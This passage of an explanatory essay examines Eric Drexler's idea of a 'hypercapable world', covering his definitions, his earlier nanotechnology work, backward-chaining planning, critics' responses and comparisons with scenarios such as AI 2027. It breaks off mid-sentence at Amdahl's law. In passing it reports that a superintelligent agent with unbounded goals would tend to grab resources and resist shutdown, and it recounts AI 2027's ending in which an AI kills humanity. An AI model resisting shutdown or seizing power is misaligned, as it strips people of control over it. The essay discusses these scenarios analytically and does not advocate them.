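# The hypercapable world: planning for a future in which AI removes the usual limits on what can be built

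## What is a hypercapable world, and where does the idea come from?

A hypercapable world is a possible future in which artificial intelligence has expanded people's ability to design, produce and deploy complex systems so much that most of today's practical limits on material and military options no longer apply. The term comes from Eric Drexler and is still largely his own. Drexler is an engineer who became famous in the 1980s for proposing machines that build things atom by atom, and he now studies the geopolitics of AI at RAND Europe, a policy research institute. He offers the hypercapable world as a planning premise, a condition that planners assume in order to work out what would follow and what they should prepare. He does not assign it a probability or a date.

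Drexler argues that if limits on production fall away, rival states have less to gain from fighting over who gets how much and more to gain from arrangements that make all of them safer. This sweeping conclusion depends in large part on exactly what "hypercapable" means.

### The definitions

The basic idea is implementation capacity. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler uses the term for the ability to design, develop, produce and deploy complex systems at scale, and to adapt them in use. A country with brilliant reactor designers that needs fifteen years to finish a reactor has rather little implementation capacity, because the term covers every step from design to use.

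A very large increase in that capacity would amount to hypercapability. Drexler (2024), in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, defines hypercapability as the ability to develop and scale up solutions swiftly for "an extraordinary range of complex problems, given coherent objectives". He defines the hypercapable world less carefully, using the phrase for the condition that hypercapability brings about. His definition of hypercapability doesn't specify who has this ability. It could be one company, two superpowers or nearly everybody, and the resulting worlds would be very different.

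Under this definition, hypercapability is the ability to get things done once somebody has decided what to do. The premise therefore implies nothing about which of the things they could do people will choose. A hypercapable government could rebuild its hospitals or its missile forces. Two hypercapable rivals, each with the coherent objective of subduing the other, would be in more danger than rivals are now, and Drexler himself warns that the transformation brings unprecedented military risks.

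He concedes in a footnote that coherent objectives are "problematic" and cites what planners call wicked problems, in which the parties disagree about what would count as a solution. His partial answer is that greater capability can often relax the trade-offs that make such problems wicked.

When Drexler writes that AI "can" do something, he means that it will eventually be able to, as the technology becomes more capable and more general. He explains this in *The Platform*, an early article on implementation capacity.

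### One case followed through: a country's energy system

In the introduction to *AI Prospects*, his series of online articles on these ideas, Drexler lists renewable energy infrastructure among the fields that AI would speed up. He does not work through an example for a whole country, so the arithmetic here is not his, and the figures are round assumptions.

A country of some tens of millions of people might need a steady 100 gigawatts to run everything, including heating, transport and industry. Getting all of it from sunlight would take decades today. Engineers would spend years on grid studies, there would be too few electricians, transformer makers would have full order books, and the government would be reluctant to pay. The premise relaxes these limits. Design systems would generate and test thousands of grid layouts in the time a team now needs for one, and robots would do much of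 the installation. If transformer factories were the bottleneck, the same systems and robots would design and build more of them. Costs would fall because skilled labour and delay account for so much of the cost of a large project. Drexler adds that limits on the supply of energy and materials would relax "dramatically", which is a weaker claim than saying they would vanish.

Physical law would still limit what can be built. Suppose that sunlight delivers an average of 150 watts to each square metre of this country, counting nights and winters. Panels that convert 20 per cent of it yield 30 watts per square metre, so the country needs about 3,300 square kilometres of panels. Panels that convert 30 per cent would cut that to about 2,200. Even panels that converted all the light would need about 670, and no improvement in design could reduce that area further. The country must also store energy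 for the night, and storage has its own physical limits.

People may also disagree about aims. Some would rather have nuclear plants than hillsides covered with solar panels or wind turbines, and coal towns want to know what will become of them. Drexler's footnote about trade-offs is somewhat persuasive here. People fight about pylons because burying a power line costs far more, so if tunnelling and cable-making became cheap, they would no longer have a reason to fight about them. Lower costs would not settle disputes over who owns the new system and collects the revenue.

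Permits and regulation fall somewhere between the two. *The Rise of AI*, a study of AI's power demand by the National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank, concludes that the United States has the technical ability to expand its gas production, pipelines and power plants enough to meet that demand, and that the main impediments are "institutional and regulatory". If that is right, permission already limits part of the energy system more than capability does, and extra capability would help little there unless the way permission works also changed. Drexler thinks it often would. He expects AI to bypass many inflexible organisations instead of reforming them, which is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

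### Forty years of the same argument

Drexler has been describing a world of this kind since the 1980s, but he began with molecular engineering, the subject of his 1981 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. *Engines of Creation* followed in 1986 and brought the word "nanotechnology" to the public. Its central device is the assembler, a molecular machine that builds objects with atomic precision. The later edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006), argues that assemblers able to copy themselves could make almost anything from common raw materials. Readers of his recent work will recognise the plan of the book, whose chapters go from "Engines of Abundance" and "Thinking Machines" through "The Limits to Growth" to "Engines of Destruction" and "Strategies and Survival".

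The public picked up a cruder version of Drexler's ideas. According to Fourmilab, a website that reviewed his later book *Radical Abundance* (2013), the popular media were soon full of robots in the bloodstream and an economy beyond scarcity, while gloomier writers worried about "grey goo", the runaway spread of self-copying machines. Drexler's own approach, which he called exploratory engineering, was drier. He studied what physics permits and left aside when anyone would build it. *My Critique Of Drexler*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes him describing the subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law".

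By the time of *Radical Abundance*, Drexler had shifted his emphasis from free-roaming assemblers to factories and had begun to connect them to public policy. In an opinion piece for the Oxford Martin School, he argued that atomically precise manufacturing could supply terawatts of cheap solar power and the means to remove excess carbon dioxide from the air within decades. He added that the path would not be short and that the greatest obstacles were institutional and informational.

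Drexler turned to AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015) looked for ways to use a superintelligent system's problem-solving ability without the risks of a superintelligent agent. In EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), the transcript of a conference talk, he distinguished two meanings of "intelligence": the ability to learn, as in an intelligent child, and the ability to perform, as in an expert. In principle, one could switch off the expert's learning and keep the performance. A second talk that year introduced "Paretotopia", his name for futures that leave almost everyone better off. The technical report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) described advanced AI as a range of services.

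Drexler's *AI Prospects* series brought these strands together from 2024. The phrase "hypercapable world" appears in the series archive by 24 October 2024, in the subtitle of an article on incoherent AI scenarios, and the definition of hypercapability followed that December. The synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, is undated, but it looks back over twenty-seven articles and cites *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, which went out to subscribers on 21 November 2025. Search engines had indexed the synthesis by mid-January 2026, so Drexler must have published it between those dates.

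Drexler still includes nanotechnology, but now only in a footnote, where he describes atomically precise mass fabrication as lacking credibility today but physically realistic. This change makes the argument easier to accept, because a reader who doubts that anyone will ever build a molecular factory can still grant that AI will speed up engineering. It also makes the size of the promised abundance harder to estimate, because Drexler no longer ties it to a specific machine that would produce it.

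### How the argument hangs together

The synthesis begins with a claim about what AI is and ends with a claim about what rival powers might do. The later parts depend on the earlier ones to different degrees.

The idea of a hypercapable world begins with treating AI as a resource. In Drexler's view, people could direct many capable systems at limited tasks, much as they direct the departments of a large organisation. He calls AI of this kind steerable, meaning that it carries out the tasks people set and has no agenda beyond them. Much writing about AI instead imagines superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically every intellectual task, as a single agent, a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions it selects for itself. Drexler does not deny that developers could build a superintelligent agent with lasting aims of its own, or that one with unbounded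 goals would tend to grab resources and resist being switched off, but he denies that great capability requires such an agent.

In his account, people then apply steerable AI to every stage of making things, including making better AI and better factories, and implementation capacity grows until the world is hypercapable.

Greater capacity then changes incentives. A contest is zero-sum when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, as when two heirs divide a fixed estate. Drexler asks what happens if the total could grow a thousandfold. A power that holds 50 units out of 100 today would hold 50,000 after that growth if it kept its half, and 90,000 if it took nine-tenths. The growth multiplies its wealth by 1,000 and the larger share by only a further 1.8, so a grab that endangers the growth looks like a poor bet. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it leaves someone better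 off and no one worse off. Drexler uses "paretotopian" more loosely, for outcomes in which almost everyone gains and almost no one loses.

States also have reason to prefer arrangements that benefit them all, because none can be confident of winning a race for AI supremacy. Drexler (2025), in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, expects such arrangements to look better as rivals come to see how vulnerable they all are.

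However, Drexler writes, "Radical abundance addresses motivation; it doesn't address security." The obstacle is the security dilemma, in which one state arms to protect itself, and its neighbours arm too because they cannot tell whether it is preparing to attack. He proposes verified defence, in which states would use their new capacity to deploy so many defensive systems that attacking would no longer be worthwhile. They would check on one another through structured transparency, arrangements that reveal agreed information to agreed parties and keep the rest secret. In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler (2025) complains that strategists credit superintelligent AI with the power to do almost anything, yet tacitly assume that it cannot make defence work.

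Drexler does not expect governments to switch from competition to cooperation now. He wants analysts to prepare plans while competition continues, so that leaders can use them when the risks of competing become too obvious to ignore.

Everything in this sequence depends on steerability. Drexler writes in *AI Options, not 'Optimism'* that superintelligence must be steerable "or nothing else matters". This position is consistent, but it means the framework offers no help if steering fails.

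The arguments depend less uniformly on capacity. The argument about incentives requires enormous growth in total wealth. Verified defence requires only the ability to produce defensive systems fast and in bulk, which a state might acquire while the rest of its economy grew at an ordinary pace. Drexler's argument from uncertainty would still stand if the thousandfold growth never came, since rivals cannot be sure even today who would win. Verification may also be dispensable. Drexler grants in a footnote that nuclear deterrence has kept the peace without it, though he considers deterrence fragile.

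Hypercapability works "given coherent objectives", but rival powers lack a coherent objective in common. The argument is therefore partly circular, because the most ambitious uses of hypercapability, such as a coordinated shift to defence, assume the cooperation that hypercapability is supposed to bring about. Drexler would presumably reply that changed incentives supply the common aim. He also expects AI to help rivals find it, by exploring more options than human staffs can and by working out agreements too intricate for unaided negotiators. That may be enough, but this part of the argument is no longer about engineering, and it is where he offers the least support.

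### How readers have received it

There has been little discussion of the programme so far. The most useful guide to it is *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt, an admirer who has read Drexler's work for more than a decade. He recommends the work but warns that it is abstract and dense, and that it tends to avoid some questions. Readers often reduce an article to a simpler claim and then dismiss that claim. Cotton-Barratt describes Drexler's strategy as a kind of judo, by which he tries to shape the situation so that the powerful are led to good outcomes by their own interests, rather than telling them what to do.

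Cotton-Barratt then lists the questions on which Drexler has little to say, while allowing that he touches on several of them in passing:

- When would people want AI agents, even with plenty of capable AI that is not agentic?
- If only a few players can afford the largest models, how concentrated will the economy become?
- Which of the many predicted effects will come first?
- How might a hypercapable world go badly wrong?
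- Where does the path branch, and what could people do to influence the branches?
- Which technical or policy work would be most valuable?

The least serious of these gaps is not knowing which effects come first, which is an inconvenience for planners. The question about agents is fundamental, because people might build autonomous agents even if nobody needs to. The premise also does not explain how the assumed world could fail, which is much of what planners would want from it.

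Other readers were much less patient. On a discussion forum that also carried the guide, several complained that the synthesis was too vague to assess because it piled up large metaphors, asserted conclusions without support and never explained a mechanism. One objected to the statement that optimisation means minimising the use of resources, since many optimisation problems involve maximising something. The statement is reasonable for the tasks Drexler was describing, which are limited and have a deadline and a budget, but a newcomer could easily miss that context. Drexler also discloses that Claude, Anthropic's language model, picked out and summarised the core ideas from his earlier articles, and that he then steered the revisions and edited the result. Cotton-Barratt conceded that the synthesis was a poor place to start and changed the guide's advice.

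The complaint is fair when applied to the synthesis alone, where a sentence such as "costs will fall, or performance will rise, or both" gives a reader nothing to test. But it is too hasty as a judgement of the whole programme, because the synthesis is an overview of longer articles, some of which do spell out their assumptions. The definition itself has a more serious problem. "Swiftly" and "extraordinary range" set no threshold, so nobody could say whether a world would qualify with ten times today's implementation capacity or would need a thousand times. The threshold matters because the argument about incentives depends on far more growth than the argument about defence does.

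A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* also raised Drexler's record, citing an evaluation of thirty-year forecasts that seven futurists made in 1995. Drexler came last, having expected working assemblers, revived cryonics patients and uploaded minds by 2026. The commenter asked why anyone should listen to him now. Another reader answered that in *Engines of Creation* Drexler had predicted a global hypertext system within a decade, when hardly anyone else did, and that he has almost entirely given up dating his technologies. Cotton-Barratt suggested that if most of the 1995 list came true within another thirty years, being wrong by a factor of two would look rather good. The critic was confident that no more than one item would. The record is good reason to distrust any date from Drexler, and some reason to ask for more than physical possibility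 before accepting his picture of what is coming. Drexler writes near the end of the synthesis, "I don't know which possibilities will become real, or when."

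## How does planning on this premise differ from forecasting technological progress?

A forecaster asks how likely a technology is and when it will arrive. Drexler assumes the capacity has arrived, picks a desirable outcome, and asks what it would require. He calls this conditional analysis because each conclusion holds only if its condition does. This approach doesn't require him to give odds or dates, but it makes his claims harder to check and to use for budgeting.

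### Working backward from a good outcome

The main technique is backward chaining, which means starting from a desired outcome and working back to the conditions it requires. Drexler sketches several such chains, including one about software. Suppose the goal is that nobody can use superintelligent AI to break into a country's hospitals and power stations. Such AI could exploit any flaw in their software, so the software must have no exploitable flaws. That more or less requires formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. People write these proofs far too slowly to cover all the software in use, so AI would have to write them. The chain ends with better tools for writing and checking proofs by machine, which a government could fund this year without knowing when the dangerous AI will come.

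Drexler contrasts "participants", who reason this way, with "spectators", who trace events forward and debate probabilities. He takes the contrast from engineering, where someone designing a dam does not ask how likely concrete is to pile up across a river. Drexler thinks spectating does harm because a good outcome now depends on several unprecedented successes. Any scenario with that many successes seems unrealistic, so analysts neglect the only ones in which things go well.

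His justification is partly about probability. If a good future requires solutions to three problems, people working on one may as well assume that the other two will be solved, since their work is wasted otherwise. In the same way, a bridge player who can make the contract only if a certain opponent holds the king plays as though that opponent has it.

Drexler writes the idea as P(solve-X) = P(solve-X | solve-Y, solve-Z), where the bar means "given". In ordinary notation, that equation would mean that solving Y and Z makes no difference to X, which is the opposite of his point. He must intend the left-hand side to cover only the worlds in which Y and Z are already solved. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligent AI has a 30 per cent chance of turning out to be steerable. If it does, secure software and stable defence each have an 80 per cent chance; if not, each has a 10 per cent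 chance. Overall, each then has a 31 per cent chance. The chance of achieving all three is 30 times 80 times 80 per cent, or about 19 per cent. A pessimist who multiplies 30, 31 and 31 per cent gets only about 3 per cent, because that calculation ignores how much easier one success makes the others.

The same reasoning can mislead when a plan affects the condition it assumes. Suppose plan A would produce an outcome worth 90 if AI is steerable and nothing otherwise, and leaves the chance of steerable AI at 50 per cent. Plan B is slower and would produce only 70 if AI is steerable, but the extra time raises that chance to 80 per cent. Planners who consider only the futures where AI is steerable will choose A, by 90 to 70, even though B has the higher expected value across all futures, by 56 to 45. Drexler recognizes that people must bring the condition about, since he tells planners to "assume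 (and seek!)" steerable superintelligence, but his procedure gives a plan no credit for making it more likely.

*AI optimization not options or optimism*, a reply to Drexler, calls the split between spectators and participants a false dichotomy, since engineers can do more when scientists predict better. The dam example shows that this is right, because the designer has to know how high the river will flood. The reply's writer supports PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a treaty to halt the race to build superintelligence, and would choose something like plan B. The reply suggests that the neglected path to success may be an international agreement to slow down, because superintelligence might have to work correctly on the first try. Backward chaining cannot settle this dispute, because a planner can start from a well-managed pause as easily as from a hypercapable world, and the two starting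 points lead to different tasks for today.

### What physical law can settle

Drexler formed this habit of mind in exploratory engineering, his earlier study of what physics permits. His model was Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian schoolteacher who worked out the theory of space rockets. Tsiolkovsky's equation, which he published in 1903, gives the speed a rocket can gain:

Δv = v × ln(m₀ / m₁)

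Here v is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the mass of the rocket with its propellant, and m₁ the mass without it. Reaching orbit takes a Δv of about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to air resistance and gravity, and burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second. The rocket must therefore weigh roughly eight times as much with its propellant as without it, which means about seven-eighths of its starting mass is propellant. That is difficult but possible, as a careful reader of the equation could have known half a century before anyone reached orbit. But nobody could have used the equation to predict when the first satellite would launch, or that governments would pay for the rockets because they wanted missiles.

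In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson accepts the physics in Drexler's book *Radical Abundance* but argues that knowing where technology could end up reveals little about how fast people will get there. Drexler's physical conclusions are consistent with technology improving at its present rate for a few more centuries. They are equally consistent with progress slowing tenfold, continuing for millennia, and leaving people at subsistence incomes. Hanson complains that Drexler writes as if the change would be sudden, with no argument beyond the fact that a mature technology would do things quickly. He points out that jet aircraft can circle the world in a day or two, but that doesn't mean the first industrial nation could have conquered it.

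Hanson guessed that in 27 years the world had come between 10 and 30 per cent of the way to full nanotechnology, so that one to three centuries remained. This estimate is rough, because those percentages imply between about 60 and 240 more years at a constant pace, and whether the pace will stay constant is in dispute. One of his readers replied that the estimate was reasonable if human minds did all the work, but that machine intelligence could speed up the work.

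This reply has become Drexler's position. His newer argument is better than the old one because AI supplies the cause of rapid change that Hanson found missing in 2013. Relying on AI also makes it a different kind of argument, similar in style to exploratory engineering but much less certain. An engineer can calculate how much propellant a rocket needs or how stiff a molecular part must be, but no comparable equation gives an upper or lower limit on how quickly a society equipped with AI could design, approve and build a power station.

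Drexler can leave out the date, but leaving out the rate of growth is a much bigger problem. In *Radical Abundance* he observed that competitors usually reach a new technology years apart, and that fast scale-up would widen the resulting gap in capabilities. Suppose one state is two years ahead of its rival. If capacity doubles every ten years, the leader has about 15 per cent more of it than the rival. If capacity doubles every six months, the leader has sixteen times as much. A planner who wants rivals to reach a safe agreement needs to know which rate to plan for, even if the date is irrelevant.

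Drexler also uses the physics to get people to take a possibility seriously. He calls a possibility realistic if sound analysis supports it, and credible if people in the mainstream will consider it. In the synthesis, he cites his article *Toward Credible Realism* for the idea that exploring credible contingencies can prepare people for realistic possibilities that the mainstream does not yet consider. A military staff that would dismiss molecular factories might still agree to study what happens if weapons production speeds up tenfold, and much of that work would be useful if production sped up a hundredfold.

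His example is molecular manufacturing. He says that a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed its physical principles in 2006 and called for research, and that political opposition then buried the report. The committee was more reserved than this suggests. It also concluded in the report, *A Matter of Size*, that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such manufacturing. A technology can therefore be "realistic" in his sense while it remains quite uncertain whether it would be worth having.

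### Scenarios that hang together

Planners who don't assign odds to scenarios need another way to separate good ones from bad ones, and Drexler's test is coherence. He warned in the subtitle of *Incoherent AI scenarios are a threat* (October 2024) that "Incoherence could be lethal." In the introduction to his series, he argues that AI speeds up design, flexible automation speeds up production, and the combination speeds up the deployment of nearly everything, from energy systems to weapons. Analysts who study these developments one at a time will therefore miss the options that appear when they combine.

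A hypothetical war game shows how an incoherent scenario could do damage. The organisers give one country, Red, superhuman AI that designs new missiles in days, and factories that make 100,000 attack drones a month. The other country, Blue, has today's air defences. Inspectors still need years of negotiation before they can visit a site, and both economies are their current size. Blue's players will probably conclude that they must strike first or give in, and a real government might remember that lesson.

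The organisers built the lesson into the game. A factory that makes 100,000 attack drones a month could also make interceptors, and AI that can find weaknesses in an enemy's software can find them in one's own. If Blue is only a year behind, it has whatever Red had last year. Cheap sensors and round-the-clock analysis would change what inspectors can check, and a country with factories like these would not have today's economy. Organisers can correct the problem by asking where each capability in a scenario came from and what else the same source would produce. The attacker may still have the advantage, but a coherent scenario need only give Blue the means that Red's technology implies and let the players find out whether they are enough.

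*AI 2027* (2025), a well-known scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a race to superintelligence. In one of its two endings, the leading AI kills humanity with biological weapons. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the AI's powers grow enormously while everybody else's defences stay about where they are. He says the same progress in biology should also bring tests that reveal an infection within hours, sensors that detect unknown viruses in the environment, and far better ways of strengthening the immune system. He estimates that these defences, together with cleaner air, might cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of ten to twenty.

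A cut of that size could decide whether an outbreak spreads or dies out. R0 is the number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. With an R0 of 8, one case leads to about 33,000 new ones in the fifth round of infection. After a tenfold cut, each case leads to only 0.8 others, so the outbreak dies out. A disease as infectious as measles, with an R0 of around 15, would still spread after a tenfold cut but not after a twentyfold one.

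Other people doubted that anyone would put such defences in place. In a discussion of *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* on the forum LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, asked why nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of the delusions that chatbots can induce. He added that even Covid-19 had not led governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in defences before the next disaster. The coherence test survives this objection, but it cannot rule out a scenario in which a country could have defended itself and did not bother, and history has plenty of examples. The writer of such a scenario should explain the neglect, and *AI 2027* would be more persuasive if it included an explanation.

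The test also applies to Drexler, who assumes that capability will grow in almost every field and that people's ability to steer AI will keep up. He argues that AI will help with oversight as it helps with everything else, but that claim needs as much support as any claim about missiles.

### Four other pictures of the future

The simplest alternative to Drexler's premise is steady growth, in which technology improves at about its historical pace. An economy growing at 2 per cent a year doubles in 35 years and takes about 350 years to grow a thousandfold. At that pace, Drexler's argument about incentives would concern the twenty-fourth century, and today's planners could safely leave it to later generations.

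Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject talk of superintelligence. In their essay and newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they treat AI as transformative in the way that electricity was, with effects that spread over decades because people, firms and regulators adapt slowly. They disagree with Drexler mostly about deployment. His definition of implementation capacity includes putting systems into use, so if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about adoption, even highly capable AI in the laboratory would not produce a hypercapable world for a long time, unless it could often bypass slow organisations.

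Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, researchers at the institute Forethought, are closer to Drexler. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. They worry that new weapons, AI-enabled dictatorships and disputes over resources in space would arrive faster than human institutions can deal with them. Their century of progress might still fall well short of Drexler's premise, since a century of 2 per cent growth multiplies output about seven times, compared with a thousandfold in his scenario. Drexler also tells planners to assume that powerful AI will help solve the problems it creates, while MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people cannot leave some of these problems to later AI, because the important decisions will come too early.

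Unlike all of these, *AI 2027* tells a single story with dates. Kokotajlo's own estimate was already later than 2027 when the scenario came out, and by November 2025 it was around 2030. Such a delay hardly affects the mechanism in the story, but it affects anyone who made plans for 2027. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, complains that its writers describe no other scenarios and do not estimate how likely others would be. That is a little harsh, since the story has two endings, though both follow from the same events up to late 2027. Drexler does not estimate the likelihood of alternatives to his premise either, but he has a better excuse because he does not present it as a prediction.

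| Picture of the future | Speed | Breadth | What stays fixed | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's premise | Unstated | Nearly everything people can design and build | Physical law and disagreement over aims | People and institutions directing many AI systems |
| Steady growth | A few per cent a year | Everything, gradually | The pace of progress | Firms, governments and consumers, as now |
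| Narayanan and Kapoor | Decades | Wide in the end, one sector at a time | The pace at which organisations adapt | People, firms and regulators |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | A century of progress in a few years | Science and technology, including weapons | The pace of human decisions | People and institutions, with AI help |
| *AI 2027* | Months, with dates | AI research first, then the economy and weapons | Other people's defences, on Buterin's reading | One leading AI, its developer and two governments |

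The column on what stays fixed distinguishes these accounts better than the column on speed. Narayanan and Kapoor assume organisations stay nearly constant and conclude that the transition will be slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same assumption about organisations, but they also assume research advances much faster, and they conclude that there will be a crisis. Drexler assumes organisations change along with everything else, which is a large part of why his world looks manageable.

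### Can a conditional claim be wrong?

A forecast can be proved wrong on a known date. Drexler's claims are about what would follow if AI brought hypercapability, so if it never does, he could be wrong about all of them and never find out.

Critics can still challenge the steps in the reasoning. The reasoning about software fails if attackers can get into a hospital's systems by tricking its staff, since no proof about a program prevents that. Critics can also look for partial cases, such as an industry in which AI has already sped up design, and see whether production and deployment followed. Drexler also gives them some ordinary predictions to check. He writes that his work is not an exercise in prediction, but says in the same article that his framework "anticipated" the move towards AI systems made of many components. He deserves some credit for that, because his 2019 picture of AI as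 a range of services was unusual at the time, and today's developers do offer a great many models and tools. But developments that do not fit the framework must then count against it.

Drexler's older predictions reflect less well on him. The assessment that ranked him last among seven futurists comes from the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2023), in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, a post announcing two essays. The Extropians were an online group of libertarian technological optimists in the 1990s, with Drexler as a prominent member. One of the essays, *Grading Extropian Predictions*, reviews the dates that Drexler, the computer scientist Nick Szabo and five others predicted in 1995 for events such as indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that eat asteroids. According to the commenter who raised the matter under *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, Drexler expected a substantial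 part of the economy to be outside the solar system by 2026.

Seven people made the same kinds of estimates, and Drexler did worst. That comparison is more telling than a list of his failed predictions, which wouldn't show whether others had done as badly. But his misses were probably not independent, and many may come from one large mistake about when assemblers would arrive. Someone who expects working assemblers early will also expect revived patients, uploaded minds and space industry early, because assemblers would make all of them easier.

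A prediction that Drexler made in *Wired* in 1993, kept in Elon University's archive of old technology predictions, combines a forecast of when a technology would arrive with a claim about what it could do. He expected trends in miniaturisation to shrink electronic devices to the size of molecules around 2015, and added that with such devices a million supercomputers of the day could fit in a pocket. The forecast was wrong. The fastest computer in 2015 filled a hall and had the speed of roughly 570,000 of the fastest machines of 1993. The claim about what molecular devices could do remains untested, because nobody has built computers out of them.

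A poor record on dates is therefore some evidence against a conditional claim, though weak. Assemblers did not arrive on time because Drexler underestimated how long it would take to put together the long chain of tools, materials, funding and trained people between a sound design and a working machine, not because physics prevented them. That chain is very close to what he now calls implementation capacity, which the hypercapable world assumes is no longer an obstacle. His claims about how easily AI will clear bottlenecks therefore need more scrutiny than his claims about what would follow once it had.

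### How much preparation is worth buying?

Planners still need at least a rough probability of a hypercapable world to decide how much to spend. Suppose fifty analysts working for two years cost $20 million, and their plans would save $2 billion if that world arrived. The work pays for itself if the chance of that world is above 1 per cent. Now suppose the government considers building $10 billion of new defensive factories, which would be worth $20 billion in the same world and nothing otherwise. The factories pay for themselves only if the chance is above 50 per cent. People who disagree widely about AI could therefore all approve the analysts, but they would have to settle their disagreement before approving the factories.

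The best defence of Drexler's method is that he is mostly asking analysts to draw up contingency plans. In the talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), he said that such ideas lay outside the Overton window, the range of policies that decision-makers are willing to consider, and would enter it as people saw large changes happening. Plans made beforehand would then be ready. They could also be useful if progress is slower, since secure software and better ways to verify agreements would be valuable in 2035 or 2060, with or without a thousandfold increase in production.

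Plans go out of date, however, so their total cost depends on when a hypercapable world would arrive. Suppose it would arrive in 2050, if it arrived at all. If the analysts had to redo their plans every three years until then, they would produce eight versions at a total cost of $160 million, and the chance of such a world needed to justify the work would rise from 1 per cent to 8 per cent. That is a modest requirement, but not every sceptic would still accept it.

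Backward chaining from a finished solar grid doesn't show whether an energy minister should act now or wait, because that depends on when the technology will arrive. The country from the energy example could order transformers and train electricians now, at today's prices, or wait for robots to do the work cheaply. If the robots arrive in five years, waiting may save a lot of money, but if they arrive in forty, the country will have gone decades without the power it needed. Drexler himself appeals to timing when he urges readers to act. He ends the synthesis with "It's later than you think", and in the introduction to the series he writes that the window for action is open but "won't remain so indefinitely".

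## How could AI speed up designing, building and deploying things?

Whether a minister should order transformers now or wait depends on how much of the work of making things AI can take over and how long the rest takes. Drexler describes in detail the work AI could take over but writes much less about the rest, which matters more the larger the hoped-for speedup.

### Five stages, from design to adaptation

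Drexler divides the work into design, development, production, deployment and adaptation, though he says the boundaries between them are not sharp. A new insulin pump, which is not his example, illustrates all five.

Design starts with what people want, such as a pump that a child can wear while swimming. Engineers turn this into a specification and compare ways of meeting it. The process is slow because they consult patients, doctors and colleagues one after another. Each alternative also takes weeks to work out, so they consider only a few. Drexler expects AI systems to help people clarify vague aims in conversation, and to propose and evaluate many more designs.

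In development, the team builds a prototype, tests it, changes it and builds another. The team spends much of the time waiting for parts and test results and, for a medical device, running trials with patients. AI could build and test prototypes faster and use the results to correct the design.

Production means making the pump in quantity. The manufacturer needs moulds and an assembly line, which suppliers may take months to build. Drexler expects AI to bring in robots and to design specialised machines that are faster and cheaper than robots. He notes that one kind of assembly machine can put together more than 300 million units of a single product a year, about ten a second, but can do nothing else. Today, such a machine makes sense only for products that sell in enormous numbers. If design became cheap, a manufacturer could afford one for a product with fewer buyers.

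Deployment covers distribution, integration and use. Hospitals have to choose the pump, connect it to their record systems and train their nurses. Drexler thinks that AI could do most of the transport and setup, and that people would need little training if they could put questions to the equipment in ordinary language.

Adaptation means changing the pump based on experience. Complaints reach the manufacturer slowly, and it may hold changes until the next model. AI could monitor pumps in use, recognise faults and collect patients' comments. Some faults need only a software update, but others require the team to repeat all five stages.

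Adaptation therefore feeds back into design. Anything that speeds up the workflow also speeds up the making of production machinery, such as moulds and assembly lines, because that machinery also has to be designed, developed and built. AI systems are products of the same workflow. They already write code for their successors and generate data to train them, and Drexler thinks this loop has begun to drive AI progress.

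Any step that AI cannot shorten limits how fast such a loop can run. Suppose a company takes twelve months to develop one generation of AI, and each generation halves the time needed for the next. The generations take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on, so any number of them fit into two years. Now suppose that every generation needs three months of training runs and tests that AI cannot shorten, and only the other nine months of work can be halved each time. The generations then take 12, 7.5, 5.25 and about 4.1 months, and so on, and the company can never produce more than four a year.

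### Going round the obstacle

Drexler responds to worries about slow steps by saying that people will often avoid them. In *The Bypass Principle*, he argues that sceptics overestimate obstacles because existing obstacles are easier to see than the alternatives to them. He describes bypass at three levels.

The smallest change is splitting up a job. A programmer specifies, designs, writes, tests and debugs software, and may also manage a team. AI can take over these tasks one at a time without replacing the programmer, whose work shifts to the rest. Epoch AI, a research group, has divided the work of an AI company's researchers into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

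At the next level, people replace a whole process. Software developers, for example, now learn what users want through rounds of meetings. Drexler imagines AI systems talking with all the users at once, checking that their requests are consistent and generating options as they talk. This would remove the need for the meetings, which AI could not speed up.

At the largest scale, a new organisation replaces an old one. A pump maker that buys plastic cases cares about their price, quality and delivery date, but little about how the supplier runs its factory. If the supplier refuses to change, a competitor built around AI can take the order. If the dealings between supplier and customer are too rigid, one company can take over both sides and automate them together.

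This is convincing for suppliers of plastic cases but less so for hospitals. Patients value a hospital's staff and reputation as well as its output, and a rival cannot acquire those by redesigning its workflow. Replacing an organisation is also a project with five stages of its own. Somebody must design the new company, set it up, and win customers who may have contracts with the old one for several years. Drexler also extends the argument to regulation, which raises separate questions about power.

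He then claims that a production system that AI can automate by 90 per cent "could leverage human effort by an order of magnitude", or tenfold. He writes that focusing on the remaining 10 per cent would distract from how disruptive this would be.

### The arithmetic of what remains

The tenfold figure is correct, and it is also a maximum. It follows from a rule named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer helps only with the parts of a calculation that they can share. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, then

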